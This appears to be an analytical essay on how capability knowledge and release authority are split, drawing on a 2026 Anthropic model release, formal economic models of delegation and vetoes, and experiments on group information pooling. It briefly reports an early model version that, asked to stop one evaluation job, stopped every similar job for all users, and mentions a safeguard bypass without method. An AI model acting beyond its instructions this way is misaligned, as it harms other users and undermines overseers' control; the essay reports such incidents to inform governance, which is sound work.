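# Who Understands a Powerful Technology and Who Decides to Release It

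## Background: capability knowledge and the power to release

The people who build and test a powerful technology usually know more about it than anyone else, but someone else often makes the final decision about its use. This separation has occurred in different forms in weapons programmes, medicine, aviation and now artificial intelligence. Economists, psychologists and historians have used different methods to study whether it does harm and which arrangement of powers limits that harm.

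### One release: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco company that trains large language models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is a long public record of tests and judgements, from which readers can trace who knew what.

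The model's builders were the first to learn what it could do. Signs during training worried them enough that, for the first time, Anthropic kept a new model out of its own staff's coding tools for 24 hours of testing. Safety staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments and combined the findings into one recommendation. Research leadership reviewed it and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February. The Responsible Scaling Officer separately judged how the model changed the company's overall assessment of catastrophic risk, using experts' written findings and conversations with employees. The leaders therefore relied mostly on summaries, with some first-hand contact. Anthropic's description of the release process does not mention its board, and directors of any company depend heavily on what managers report to them.

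Outside testers, including government organisations, had access to the model before the announcement and examined it for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Customers knew little about the model beyond their own use of it. The outside partners in the pilot had reported no serious incidents, and it was Anthropic that urged them to keep the model out of settings where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

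The government's role grew two months later. On 9 June Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with strong safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic, which could not check nationality, suspended it for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described the same bypass as opening the full cyber abilities of the restricted version. An official told the outlet that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. A source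 close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. Anthropic's comparison is specific enough to check, though the company had an obvious stake in the result. On 12 June the government had the power to stop the release, Amazon had the finding that prompted it to act, and Anthropic had the means to test that finding against other models.

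### What there is to know

*Capability knowledge* is knowledge of what a system can do, how it fails, and how sure anyone can be of either. It includes impressions that nobody has written down yet. Some parts of this knowledge are easier to pass on than others.

Measured results are the easiest to communicate to decision-makers outside the technical staff. In one test, Mythos Preview made a program for training language models run about 52 times faster. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work. A director with no technical training can understand that result. But the model exceeded the human-level thresholds on the whole set of such tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use the set to show that a model fell short of dangerous ability.

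The remaining evidence was largely tacit and came from the impressions of people who had used the model every day. Anthropic asked 18 of its staff about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. The company suspected that follow-up questions would lower those numbers, but did not ask any. It judged that the model could not dramatically accelerate AI research mainly on the basis of the Responsible Scaling Officer's own reading of daily work, and said the basis for that reading was "inherently difficult" to make legible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, wrote more bluntly about the November successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thought this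 mostly produced good decisions, but rejected the company's decision on automated research.

Summaries are most likely to omit the known gaps in testing. The automated tests for Mythos Preview could not imitate long working sessions on networked computers, which is where the worst behaviour appeared. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. One earlier version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, stopped all similar jobs for every user. None of the most worrying behaviour had appeared in the 24-hour review. A gap can also change a decision by itself. In the system card for a later pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk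 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

One remedy is the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can convey scores and admitted gaps well, but staff impressions rather badly. *Compartmentalisation*, which limits each person's knowledge to what their task requires, has the opposite effect. It is usually done for secrecy, as in the Manhattan Project, but it can keep a worrying score from the person able to interpret it. Anthropic faced a mild form of this trade-off in its 24-hour review, where a small testing group was safer but tried the model in fewer settings than the whole staff would have.

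### Release as a series of choices

The *release decision* is the choice of whether to put a system to use, who may use it, and under what conditions. A *frontier AI company*, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, rarely makes this decision in a single step.

The earliest choice is whether to continue training. Anthropic also uses its risk assessments to make this choice, and it changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times after seeing incidents. The next choice concerns *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever sells it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that employees may work with versions that have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems, and that outsiders see almost none of this use. They also argue that internal deployment affects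 everything that follows, because companies use their best systems to build the next ones. Anthropic staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the April announcement.

Partners then received limited access, only for cybersecurity work, and general sale began with Fable 5 in June. By November the decision was almost entirely about the conditions of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos.

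Different people may decide at each step, with different knowledge. By the time a board or a regulator considers general sale, the company may have been relying on the system for months. Some steps are also easier to reverse than others. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot retrieve every copy.

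### Five degrees of involvement

How much say should the people with capability knowledge have over release? Suppose a company is about to sell a model that balances small electricity grids, and its chief evaluator has found that the model sometimes mistakes a frozen sensor for a calm grid. The example keeps her finding fixed and varies only her position.

1. **Informed.** On Monday she learns that sales begin on Thursday. Nobody has asked her about sensors.
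2. **Consulted.** The chief executive asks for her assessment before deciding, reads it, and goes ahead. He owes her no reply.
3. **Dissent on record.** She files a written objection, and the chief executive must answer it in writing before the sale. He can still go ahead, but the objection and his answer stay on file. A fixed route of this kind, by which a technical objection reaches the decider and must be answered, is a *dissent channel*.
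4. **Veto.** She stops the sale until the engineers fix the fault, and nobody in the company can overrule her. A *veto* is the power of one person or body to stop a decision without anyone else's agreement. She cannot order a sale that the chief executive does not want.
5. **Sole decision.** She alone chooses whether to sell the model, to which grids and when. The chief executive carries out her choice.

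These degrees describe *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever holds the information. If the chief executive approves whatever the evaluator recommends because he cannot judge it himself, the evaluator has nearly the power of a sole decider, even though she is formally only consulted. Conversely, an evaluator with a veto has little real authority if the engineers never show her the sensor logs, or if she learns of the sale after the contracts are signed. The degree can also differ between choices in the series, so the same evaluator might hold a veto over general sale but have no say in internal deployment.

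### Blind deciders and interested builders

The argument for moving the evaluator up that scale is that people who don't understand a system can't weigh its benefits and risks. They see the good scores but don't learn of the tester's unease. A company may then sell a system with failures its executives never heard about, or a government may halt one whose dangers it has overrated. But people who know a system well can also misjudge it. Anthropic admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk from the early versions of Mythos Preview when it first deployed them internally, even though the people making that decision were about as well informed as anyone could have been.

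The case against rests partly on motive. People who have spent years on a system tend to be proud of it and want to see it used. They may also own part of the company. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, and it had since filed for a share listing, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fear of rivals also encourages release, and Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise offers competitive advantages "too valuable to forego". But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale although, by its own account, its safety policy did not require it to. This is some evidence against the view that builders always lean towards release, but it does not show what the company would do if a competitor were a month ahead.

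Builders also lack a mandate to decide on release, however good their intentions. Knowing how often a model misreads a sensor does not settle how many blackouts a town should risk for cheaper power. That is a judgement about other people's interests, and skill in training models gives nobody the right to make it for them. But the same objection applies to the chief executive, whom the town did not elect either. It therefore supports some public authority over the decision, but is a poor reason to transfer the decision from builders to executives.

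The two worries can both be right, since one is about what deciders know and the other is about what builders want and are entitled to choose. Much then depends on whether deciders can learn what a technology can do without being influenced by the builder's stake in it. That would be fairly easy if someone could write down everything known about its capabilities, but the staff impressions behind the Mythos judgements suggest that nobody can yet.

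### Builders and testers

Independent testing is a partial solution, because a tester may know much about a technology without having built it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR judged some of the same evidence differently from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

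Independent testers have less access to a developer's systems than the developer does. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the removal. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but have to take much of the basis for it on trust.

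Independence also comes in degrees. Amazon's researchers did not build Fable 5, but Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic also let some customers run their own tests of Fable 5 before its launch. Such customers take no pride in having built the product, but their plans depend on getting it.

### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on who should decide, and none can replace the others. Formal models, which are small mathematical descriptions of people with different information and interests, give the conditions under which handing over a decision is beneficial, but they do not establish whether a real company meets those conditions. Experiments isolate causes by changing one thing at a time, usually with volunteers who have little at stake. Archives and accident inquiries trace single cases, sometimes hour by hour, but they cannot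 show how often ignored warnings turn out to be wrong, because few people investigate a launch that went well.

Company rules show intentions, but even a company that publishes a great deal can depart from them in practice. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed its own policy's deadline for explaining how Mythos changed its assessment of risk.

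## Formal models: when the decision should go to those who know

Since nobody can yet write down everything that builders know about a system, a company can either pass on as much as possible to whoever decides or give the decision to the people who already know. Economists have studied this choice since *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued against central planning. Hayek thought that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that a planning board would receive it only as statistics, which leave out small differences that may matter a great deal to a given decision. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed about the rest of the economy from prices. Prices are less help with a release, because an engineer can't learn from any market how much a blackout harms the people who sit through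 it.

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, studied this problem within firms. They call knowledge general if it is cheap to pass on and specific if it is expensive. Giving a decision to the person with specific knowledge saves the cost of passing it on, but that person has their own aims, so the owner must spend money measuring and correcting what they do. The decision should go wherever the sum of these two costs is lowest. Benchmark scores are fairly general knowledge, while the impressions of staff who use a model every day are highly specific. So the more a release depends on those impressions, the stronger the case for letting the staff decide. How much stronger depends on how far the staff's aims differ from those of whoever would otherwise decide, and working that out takes some mathematics.

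### How much a biased expert can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An expert who knows a fact sends a message to a decider, who then acts. The expert can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose the company with the grid-balancing model must choose how widely to sell it. The right breadth is x, where 0 means no grids and 1 means all of them, and every value in that range is equally likely beforehand. The lead engineer knows x, but the chief executive does not. The chief executive picks a breadth a and suffers a loss of (a − x)², so big mistakes are much worse for him than small ones. The engineer's loss is (a − x − b)², so whatever x is, her ideal breadth exceeds his by b, which is her bias. Both of them know b.

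Full honesty can't last here. If the chief executive believed every report, the engineer would report x + b and get what she wants. He can foresee this, so he doesn't assume her reports are accurate.

Vague reports can still be truthful. Suppose she only tells him which of several intervals x falls in, and he picks the middle of that interval. She will report truthfully as long as an engineer whose x lies exactly on a boundary doesn't care which of the two neighbouring intervals she names. Her favourite breadth at that point is b above the boundary, so the midpoints of the two intervals must be equally far from that breadth. Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* that this requires the upper interval to be 4b longer than the lower one. Since the intervals keep getting longer and must all fit between 0 and 1, the most there can be is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below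 1.

With N intervals, the chief executive's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss he would have if the intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With b = 0.05 there are three intervals, running from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. One message covers more than half of all the possibilities, and his loss is about 0.016. This is the best case for advice, since there is always another equilibrium in which she says nothing useful and he ignores her. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

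### Letting the expert decide

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this kind of advice with handing over the decision. An engineer in charge always picks x + b, so the chief executive loses b². With b = 0.05 that is 0.0025, less than a sixth of what he loses by listening to her and deciding himself. Her advice conveys only part of what she knows, whereas a decision she makes herself uses all of it and is off by only b. When the bias is small, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, so halving the bias halves that loss but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

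Delegation stops being the better choice once the conflict is large relative to the decider's own uncertainty. With b = 0.3, not even two intervals fit, so the engineer can convey nothing. The chief executive then picks 0.5 and loses 0.083, which is less than the 0.09 he would lose by delegating.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the whole range and adds an option that Bengt Holmström had analysed in the 1970s, in which the expert decides freely up to a ceiling. The best ceiling in this example is 1 − b. These are the chief executive's expected losses:

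| Bias b | Intervals in the best advice | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

In the row for 0.27, the two disagree so much that nothing the engineer says is credible, yet the chief executive still does better by letting her choose than by guessing. In the last row, full delegation fails, but delegation with a ceiling does much better than keeping the decision. For a release, the ceiling could be a standing rule that the technical staff may sell to a certain number of grids on their own judgement but need someone else's agreement to sell to more. Setting the ceiling well requires some idea of b.

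Dessein found that a decider who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that a veto lets the chief executive react to each proposal, so the expert shapes her proposals around his reactions, whereas a ceiling is fixed in advance. But Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, cite a model of investment in which a veto can beat delegation even when the expert's bias is small, because it deters her from proposing certain poor projects.

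### What bias means for a release

Bias in these models is the gap between what two people would choose if they knew the same facts. It does not imply dishonesty or poor judgement. Builders would probably favour wider release than a disinterested person would, because they take pride in their work, own shares and fear rivals. A safety evaluator may lean the other way, since people will blame her for an accident but seldom for a delay. The equations are the same in either direction. A chief executive with sales targets may lean further towards release than anyone, and then part of the engineer's "bias" comes from the chief executive's own leaning. Nobody has a way to measure the bias, b, for a real company, so the table shows only the shape of the trade-off.

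Its large advantage for delegation also depends on the decision being a matter of degree. Garfagnini and colleagues studied a yes-or-no decision, where the expert sees imperfect evidence about whether a project is good and gains something extra if a good one goes ahead. As long as her bias is not too large, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. With only two possible actions, she can't exaggerate slightly, and the decider follows her "yes" because it is still strong enough evidence that the project is good. Suppose he thinks a system has a 40% chance of being good, and that a good release gains as much as a bad one loses. In the version of their model that they solve explicitly, he follows her advice until her extra gain from a good release reaches five times his own gain. Beyond that point he ignores her advice and refuses, which leaves him better off than if he had delegated.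 If he also has some information of his own, he does better by taking her advice than by delegating to her.

Who holds formal authority may therefore affect the terms of a release more than the final decision to go ahead. Much of a release decision now concerns terms, and a biased expert has plenty of room to slant her advice on them.

### Overruling and the effort to find out

In the models so far, the expert knows the facts from the start. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997), both sides have to work to learn them, and who holds authority affects how hard each of them works. An agent and her principal can each investigate a set of possible projects, and each may learn nothing. A principal who has learned nothing approves whatever the agent proposes, since a blind choice would probably be worse. She then has real authority, although he still has formal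 authority. A principal who has learned the facts picks the project he likes best. The agent's work therefore benefits her only when he has learned nothing, and the more often he learns the facts and overrules her, the less she investigates.

Suppose, for illustration, that her favourite project gives him 90% of what his own would, his favourite gives her half of what hers would, and the burden of her effort rises with its square. If he can overrule her and each of them learns the facts half the time, he gets on average 72.5% of the best possible result. If he gives up the right to overrule, she learns the facts 75% of the time and he gets 80%. If he keeps the right but is so busy that he learns the facts only a fifth of the time, he gets nearly 78%, more than when he was better informed. These figures leave out the burden of his own effort, and including it would favour the busy principal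 further.

The agent may also withhold information. Aghion and Tirole add an early stage in which she can share information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. An agent with formal authority always gains from sharing it, but a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the principal's stays silent, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule her. This is a problem for any company that keeps its evaluators in a purely advisory role and relies on them to raise half-formed worries early.

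Deimen and Szalay (2017) reach the opposite conclusion by letting the expert choose what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision himself studies whatever serves his own preferred action. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the decider will discount self-serving advice, so he has a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both of them. Keeping the decision and taking the expert's advice can then work better than delegating. The two results are compatible because they address different problems. If the worry is that evaluators have stopped looking hard, the remedy is to give them more say, but if they look hard at the wrong risks, making them persuade someone may work better. Both models assume that people respond to incentives as the equations describe, which experiments on authority can test.

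### Several vetoes in a row

A company can require several people to agree instead of leaving the decision to one expert or one executive. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare ways of combining fallible reviewers. They weigh the rejection of good projects against the acceptance of bad ones, and both against the cost of further review. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so each level has a veto. In a polyarchy, approval from any one unit is enough.

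Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers each have a veto, 81% of safe systems (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of unsafe ones get through. With three such reviewers, the figures fall to 73% and 0.8%. If either of two reviewers can approve a system alone, 99% of safe systems and 36% of unsafe ones get through.

Whether another veto is worth having depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much damage they do. If 10 out of 100 systems are unsafe, adding a second reviewer blocks about eight more safe systems and 1.6 more unsafe ones. The second reviewer is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about five times as much harm as a safe one does good. For a third reviewer to be worthwhile, it must do more than about 23 times as much. That threshold might be easy to reach for a model that helps people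 attack computer networks and hard to reach for one that drafts emails.

These figures depend largely on reviewers making independent errors, and reviewers of AI systems often don't. They may read the same test report, and if the tests can't imitate long working sessions, as Anthropic's could not for Mythos Preview, all the reviewers lack the same evidence. Suppose that for half of all unsafe systems the reviewers in effect share a single verdict, while their needless objections to safe systems stay independent. Two vetoes then pass 12% of unsafe systems, three pass 10.4%, and adding more never brings the figure below 10%. The vetoes still block as many safe systems as before. For the second reviewer to be worth having, an unsafe release must now do about ten times as much harm as a safe one does good. Adding one reviewer who ran different tests would help more than adding several who read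 the same report.

Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that others will check. Garfagnini and colleagues found this for a biased expert under a rule of unanimous consent. Her vote to accept takes effect only if the principal also accepts, so she has less reason to be cautious. If adding a second veto led both reviewers to pass 45% of unsafe systems, the pair would let through slightly more than the 20% that one careful reviewer passes alone. This matters for proposals to add second vetoes at AI companies, because it is easier to add a signatory than to keep each one careful.

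Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, discusses an engineering theorem that a designer can build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable parts. The proof requires an unlimited number of parts, which to an economist implies an unlimited cost.

### When any one developer can release

Several companies with similar systems form a polyarchy whether they want to or not, since a dangerous capability becomes available as soon as one of them releases it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every developer cares only about the common good. If five developers independently assess a harmful release, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41%.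 With twenty developers, it rises to 88%.

The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may well be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Each developer in the example is well informed and right 90% of the time, so moving the decision to those who know does not solve the problem. Better review inside each company helps only somewhat. If all five companies had the same unsafe system and each relied on a single reviewer from the earlier example, the chance that at least one company would release it would be 67%. If each company had two independent reviewers who could both veto a release, the chance would still be 18.5%.

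As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which developers would give some weight to the others' judgement before acting alone. They could do this by following a majority vote, which in the example of the five developers would wrongly favour release less than 1% of the time. A stricter rule would let any developer block a release, but if each had a 10% chance of misjudging a good release as harmful, the group would block 41% of good releases.

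*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting without society's consent usually does more good than harm. This could well be true of initiatives in general, and the arithmetic does not contradict it, since it only covers cases in which the release is harmful. The reply is least convincing where a single mistake could be very large and irreversible. Shared evidence also weakens the curse. If the five developers reached a common verdict half the time, the 41% figure would fall to about 25%. Correlated judgement therefore reduces the danger from developers who can each release on their own, though it also makes a chain of vetoes less effective.

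### Where the assumptions fail

The case for delegation assumes that the decider knows which way the expert leans. Ottaviani considers an expert who is equally likely to be too keen or too cautious. Advice then beats full delegation even when the bias is small, because the decider can take moderate reports at face value and ignore extreme ones. The gain is slight, with a loss of 0.0023 against 0.0025 at a bias of 0.05. The difference is larger when some readers are naive and the expert can't tell which ones. If half of them would take her report literally, she exaggerates by twice her bias. Sophisticated readers correct for this and learn the exact truth, while naive readers lose 0.01, four times what they would have lost by letting her decide. Something like this could happen whenever a company writes one document for both sceptical specialists and trusting customers.

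Cheap talk also assumes that nobody can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models of verifiable disclosure, in which an expert can withhold evidence but can't lie. In those models, if the chief executive knows that the sensor tests exist and the engineer doesn't show him the results, he can assume they were bad. This weakens the case for delegation where the knowledge consists of test scores, but not where it consists of staff impressions. The decider can also ask more than one person. Lu (2017) finds that consulting several biased experts does not reveal everything, but that choosing experts with small, opposite biases helps. A builder and a safety evaluator might make a good pair, provided that neither one's preferences are too far from the decider's.

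The expert, too, may know only part of what matters. Engineers who understand the model may not know what grid operators know about the town's hospitals and winter demand. Garfagnini and colleagues point to later work on experts who see only one side of a problem. In that work, delegating the decision to such experts can be better or worse than asking for their advice, even when their biases are small.

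A release usually involves several decisions, which may favour sharing control. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) studies a principal with two linked activities. When they are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, giving the agent control of one can improve her advice about the other enough to make up for the loss of control. When one activity replaces the other, sharing control makes communication worse. If thorough internal testing makes a wide launch more valuable, a company might let its evaluators run the tests and expect franker advice about the launch. If the evaluators see testing as a way to delay the launch, the same arrangement could make their advice less frank.

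Reversibility matters more. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. The principal steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost, so the agent keeps most of her reasons to investigate. This suits a model on the company's own servers, but published weights cannot be recalled, so for them contingent delegation becomes full delegation. The squared losses in the advice model have a related weakness, since they treat a release that is too wide as no worse than one that is too narrow by the same amount. Where only a release that is too wide is permanent, the table is too favourable to an expert who leans towards release.

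The models' most serious omission is everyone outside the company. They include only the losses of the decider and the expert, and their recommendations depend only on the decider's. Suppose the bias is again 0.3, but the safety evaluator knows x and wants exactly what the public wants, while the chief executive wants sales to go 0.3 wider. Nothing she tells him is credible, so he chooses blind and sets the breadth at 0.8. His average loss is 0.083 and would be 0.09 if he let her decide, so he keeps the decision. The public's average loss is 0.173 under his choice and would be zero under hers. In such a case the chief executive is the wrong person to choose who decides, and someone with authority over him has to make the argument for giving the evaluator a say.

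## Experiments: how knowledge is lost in groups and hierarchies

In experiments, groups lose knowledge even when every member wants the best answer. This differs from the formal models, where a decision-maker misses part of what an expert knows because the two want different things. People in experiments also keep or hand over decisions for reasons that the models leave out.

### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

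Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students at an American university to choose the best of three candidates for student president, in groups of four. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes, four neutral ones and four unattractive ones. Each of his rivals had four attractive, eight neutral and four unattractive. In 18 groups, every member read the full list of attributes. In the others, each member read all of A's unattractive attributes but only two of his eight attractive ones, a different two for each member. These groups still had the full list between them, and were warned in the instructions that their members' information might differ.

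Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups that reached a decision with divided information. In the version that made candidate B look best, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information if their members began by disagreeing over B and C, but these groups chose A no more often. No group with divided information chose A unless at least two members had favoured him from the start, which suggests that a committee's only safety evaluator may struggle to persuade the others.

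The failure seems to have two causes. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows, because any of the four can mention it. People also argue for what they already prefer. After the discussion, the students with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read beforehand. Groups also repeat shared arguments, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to discount the repetition.

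Psychologists call a task of this kind a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of such tasks in 2012. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one experiment with students in Ohio. According to the same article, larger groups usually talk for longer but spend a greater share of the time on what everyone knows, and they don't necessarily decide better, so adding people to a committee is a poor remedy.

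### A release committee with three warnings

Suppose three people must decide whether to release the grid-balancing model. All of them know that it cut costs in a pilot and that it passed the standard tests. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The evaluator knows that the model can mistake a frozen sensor for a calm grid.
- The sales manager knows that the first buyer's sensors freeze in hard winters.
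- The operations engineer knows that the buyer's staff need 20 minutes to take back manual control.

If every fact counts equally, all three members favour release, because each arrives with two reasons to release and one to wait. But they share the same two reasons to release, and each has a different reason to wait, so the group as a whole has two reasons to release and three to wait. The warnings are also more serious than their number suggests, because together they describe a winter blackout that none of the three could have foreseen alone.

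If each member independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, each reason for release comes up in 78% of meetings (1 − 0.6³) and each warning in 40%. All three warnings come up in the same meeting only 6% of the time (0.4³). Even if the chance of mentioning each fact rises to 80%, all three come up only about half the time. These figures leave out the influence of members' first preferences, which would make things worse.

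Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the facts everyone in the group shares support the wrong choice. The results show how badly groups handle that situation but not how often it arises, and in many companies the shared facts probably support the right choice. Compartmentalisation makes misleading shared facts more likely because it increases the number of things that only one person knows.

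Other differences favour a real committee. The students handed in their sheets before the discussion and relied on memory, while a committee can consult the test reports as it talks. The reports should help members recall scores, but not impressions that nobody wrote down. Colleagues may also pool knowledge better than strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave small groups clues to a crime. Groups of strangers were most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups containing people who knew each other did best when each member had clues of their own.

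Stasser and Titus called A the best candidate only in the sense that the available information favoured him. A release committee has a harder task, because the sales manager may doubt that the sensor fault is real, and even the members' combined information may not include the fact that matters.

### What helps a group to pool its knowledge

In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much members discussed information that one of them alone had, not on how thoroughly they discussed what they all knew, so a remedy has to get people to say what only they know.

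PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists several methods from a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues. People who try to recall the relevant facts before a meeting are more likely to mention the ones that only they know. It also helps to tell members who is expert in what, so they know whom to ask. A release committee could use both methods with little effort, though the list doesn't give the size of their effects. The list also includes disagreement among members, which did not help in the experiment by Stasser and Titus. This may be because their students disagreed about which of two inferior candidates to choose, so few had reason to bring up A's merits.

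A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. In one experiment, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The improvement in decisions may be smaller when the facts in favour of the right answer are more deeply hidden.

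Sharing every fact may not be enough, because people judge new facts partly by whether they fit what they already prefer. One set of experiments suggested that almost half of all groups would still fail for this reason with all the facts. This is a reason to collect each member's warnings in writing before anyone states a preference. The grid committee would then at least see all three warnings, although its members might still explain them away.

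### Holding on to a decision

A committee can lose knowledge without anyone intending it, but an executive who keeps a decision that someone else would make better does so by choice. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested how often people make that choice, using a card game for money based on Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. The players were mainly students in Zurich.

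A principal and an agent faced 35 face-down cards. One card was worth 40 points to the principal, another was worth 40 to the agent, and the rest were worth nothing. They could instead settle for a visible card worth 10 points to each of them. At the start of each of ten rounds, the principal could give the agent the right to decide. Both players could then spend points on a better chance of seeing every card. Whoever held the right to decide picked a card, and the other could only recommend one.

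In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points. Their interests were so close that a principal who wanted to earn the most should always have delegated. Principals did so in only 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned 30.4% and 44.5% more, respectively, than those who did not. In the other two versions, the agent's card paid the principal only 20 points, so keeping control was the right choice, and principals kept it about 85% of the time.

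Principals who delegated may have differed in other ways from those who kept control, so the gap in earnings could overstate the gain from delegating. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work. Based on those expectations, principals would have earned more by delegating in 68% of the cases where they kept control in the first version, and in 92% in the second. Inexperience explains only part of the reluctance. In a longer game with larger gains from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

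Part of the reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated, found out where the good cards were, and then saw the agent choose differently. They were less likely to delegate in the next round, even though knowing where the good cards were had no effect on what the agent's choice paid them.

The subordinates' behaviour is just as relevant to a company's evaluators. Between 30% and 50% of the subordinates, depending on the version, made no effort to see the cards, although a little effort cost little and would almost always have been worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people who expect to be overruled will investigate less, but the drop was larger than predicted. Real evaluators have professional pride and a reputation to protect, so few would stop looking altogether. A company that often overrules its evaluators should still expect them to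 look less hard than their pay and job descriptions would suggest.

### Handing down the blame

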